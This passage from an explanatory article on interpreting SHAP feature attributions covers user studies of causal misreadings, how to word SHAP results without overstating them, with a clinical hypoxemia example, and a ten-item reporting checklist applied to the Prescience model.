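Small studies have found readers doing this. In *EUCA* (2021), participants saw bar charts of feature importance for tasks such as valuing a house. Some assumed the features were causes, usually when they wanted to improve the predicted outcome, and tended to plan their actions around the longest bars. A homeowner who reads a chart this way might spend money on the feature with the longest bar, even if it only indicates an expensive neighbourhood.

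Participants in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) generally read the ranking of features correctly, but four of them made a related mistake about the model itself. They took the sign and size of a contribution to show which way to change the feature, which is wrong for the capital gain of $2,174 in the census example. Participants also assumed that a pattern they saw for one applicant would hold for others.

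A different plot did not solve the problem. Participants had tried to use the contributions to work out how one applicant's prediction would change as a feature varied. When they saw curves that showed this directly, all of them tried to work out the ranking of features from the curves' slopes or shapes. People seem to fill in whatever an explanation leaves out, so an interface could offer both kinds of information and label which questions each can be used to answer.

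Neither study shows how common these mistakes are among experienced forecasters. But Wang and colleagues' review of business papers found that many researchers also treat explanations as evidence about the world, so expertise is unlikely to prevent the mistakes entirely. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) argues that the format encourages this mistake, because a list of features that contributed to a prediction looks like a list of reasons why something happened.

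### Wording a SHAP explanation

Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of unsupported causal statement that have appeared in applied papers:

- A feature caused the prediction.
- Increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution.
- One feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon.

The first statement is the easiest to correct. Janzing and colleagues argue that the numbers entered into a model do cause its output, so the statement mainly needs to include how much the feature contributed and what that contribution is compared with. The second treats a SHAP value as a slope, and the third treats it as a fact about the world.

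Subtler overstatements are also common. *Integrating Feature Selection, Machine Learning, and SHAP Explainability*, a paper on severe pancreatitis, says that its model "explains why a given patient is at high risk". SHAP explains why the model's forecast is high, which may not be why the patient is in danger. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies* is more careful, describing a feature with a high SHAP value as "influential for the model, not necessarily causally related to the outcome".

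Someone might summarise the Prescience display for the liver cancer patient like this:

> Low tidal volume is raising this patient's risk of low oxygen by 40%.

SHAP supports a narrower statement:

> Compared with typical cases, this patient's low tidal volume multiplied the model's forecast odds of low oxygen in the next five minutes by 1.4.

The new sentence describes the forecast instead of the patient's body, and includes the comparison and the period. It also uses odds instead of risk. Multiplying the odds by 1.4 raises a risk of 30% to 37.5%, a relative increase of 25%, not 40%. The sentence leaves open whether increasing the tidal volume would help. An anaesthesiologist may have good medical reasons to think so, but those reasons should appear separately so that nobody mistakes them for SHAP results.

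The clinicians who rated SHAP plots also saw the statement "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". The 15% figure could come from rerunning the model with the lower cholesterol value, but not from a SHAP value. A doctor would need evidence from treatment before promising that decrease to a patient.

### The ten-item checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose their checklist for any study that reports feature attributions. The right-hand column applies it to the Prescience preprint, which came out almost nine years earlier.

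| What to report | Prescience |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and the output to explain | XGBoost; log-odds of hypoxemia |
| 2. Feature groups and form of display | One group per measurement; odds multipliers |
| 3. Reference cases | 20 medians that summarise the dataset |
| 4. Treatment of unknown features | Values from the reference cases, without regard to known features |
| 5. Choice of feature sets | Sets with the highest weights |
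| 6. Axioms that hold | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy property, additivity |
| 7. Approximation error and random seeds | Sampling until the variance is small enough |
| 8. Effect of randomising the model or training labels | None reported |
| 9. Test of faithfulness or stability | Comparison with changing one feature group at a time |
| 10. Known failure modes | Remaining confounding; effects of treatment |

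Prescience does well on most items. For the ninth, the researchers replaced one group of features with values from other cases and measured the change in the model's output. These changes agreed closely with the Shapley values for exhaled carbon dioxide (R² of 0.92) and inspired oxygen (0.81). The entry for the seventh item is too vague for anyone to reproduce the values exactly, because it doesn't define "small enough".

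The seventh item is easy to get wrong even with the checklist. In a sample report for a credit-risk model, Sarpong and Commey use interventional TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference records and describe the computation as exact, with no sampling error. That description overlooks the choice of background sample and the shap package's default limit of 100 records. A better entry would state how many records the software actually used and how much the values changed with another sample.

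None of the ten items measures whether readers understood the explanation. A few intended users could take a short test on what a contribution compares the forecast with, whether raising the feature would raise the forecast, and whether changing it in reality would change the outcome. For the last two questions, the right answer will often be that the plot doesn't show this.
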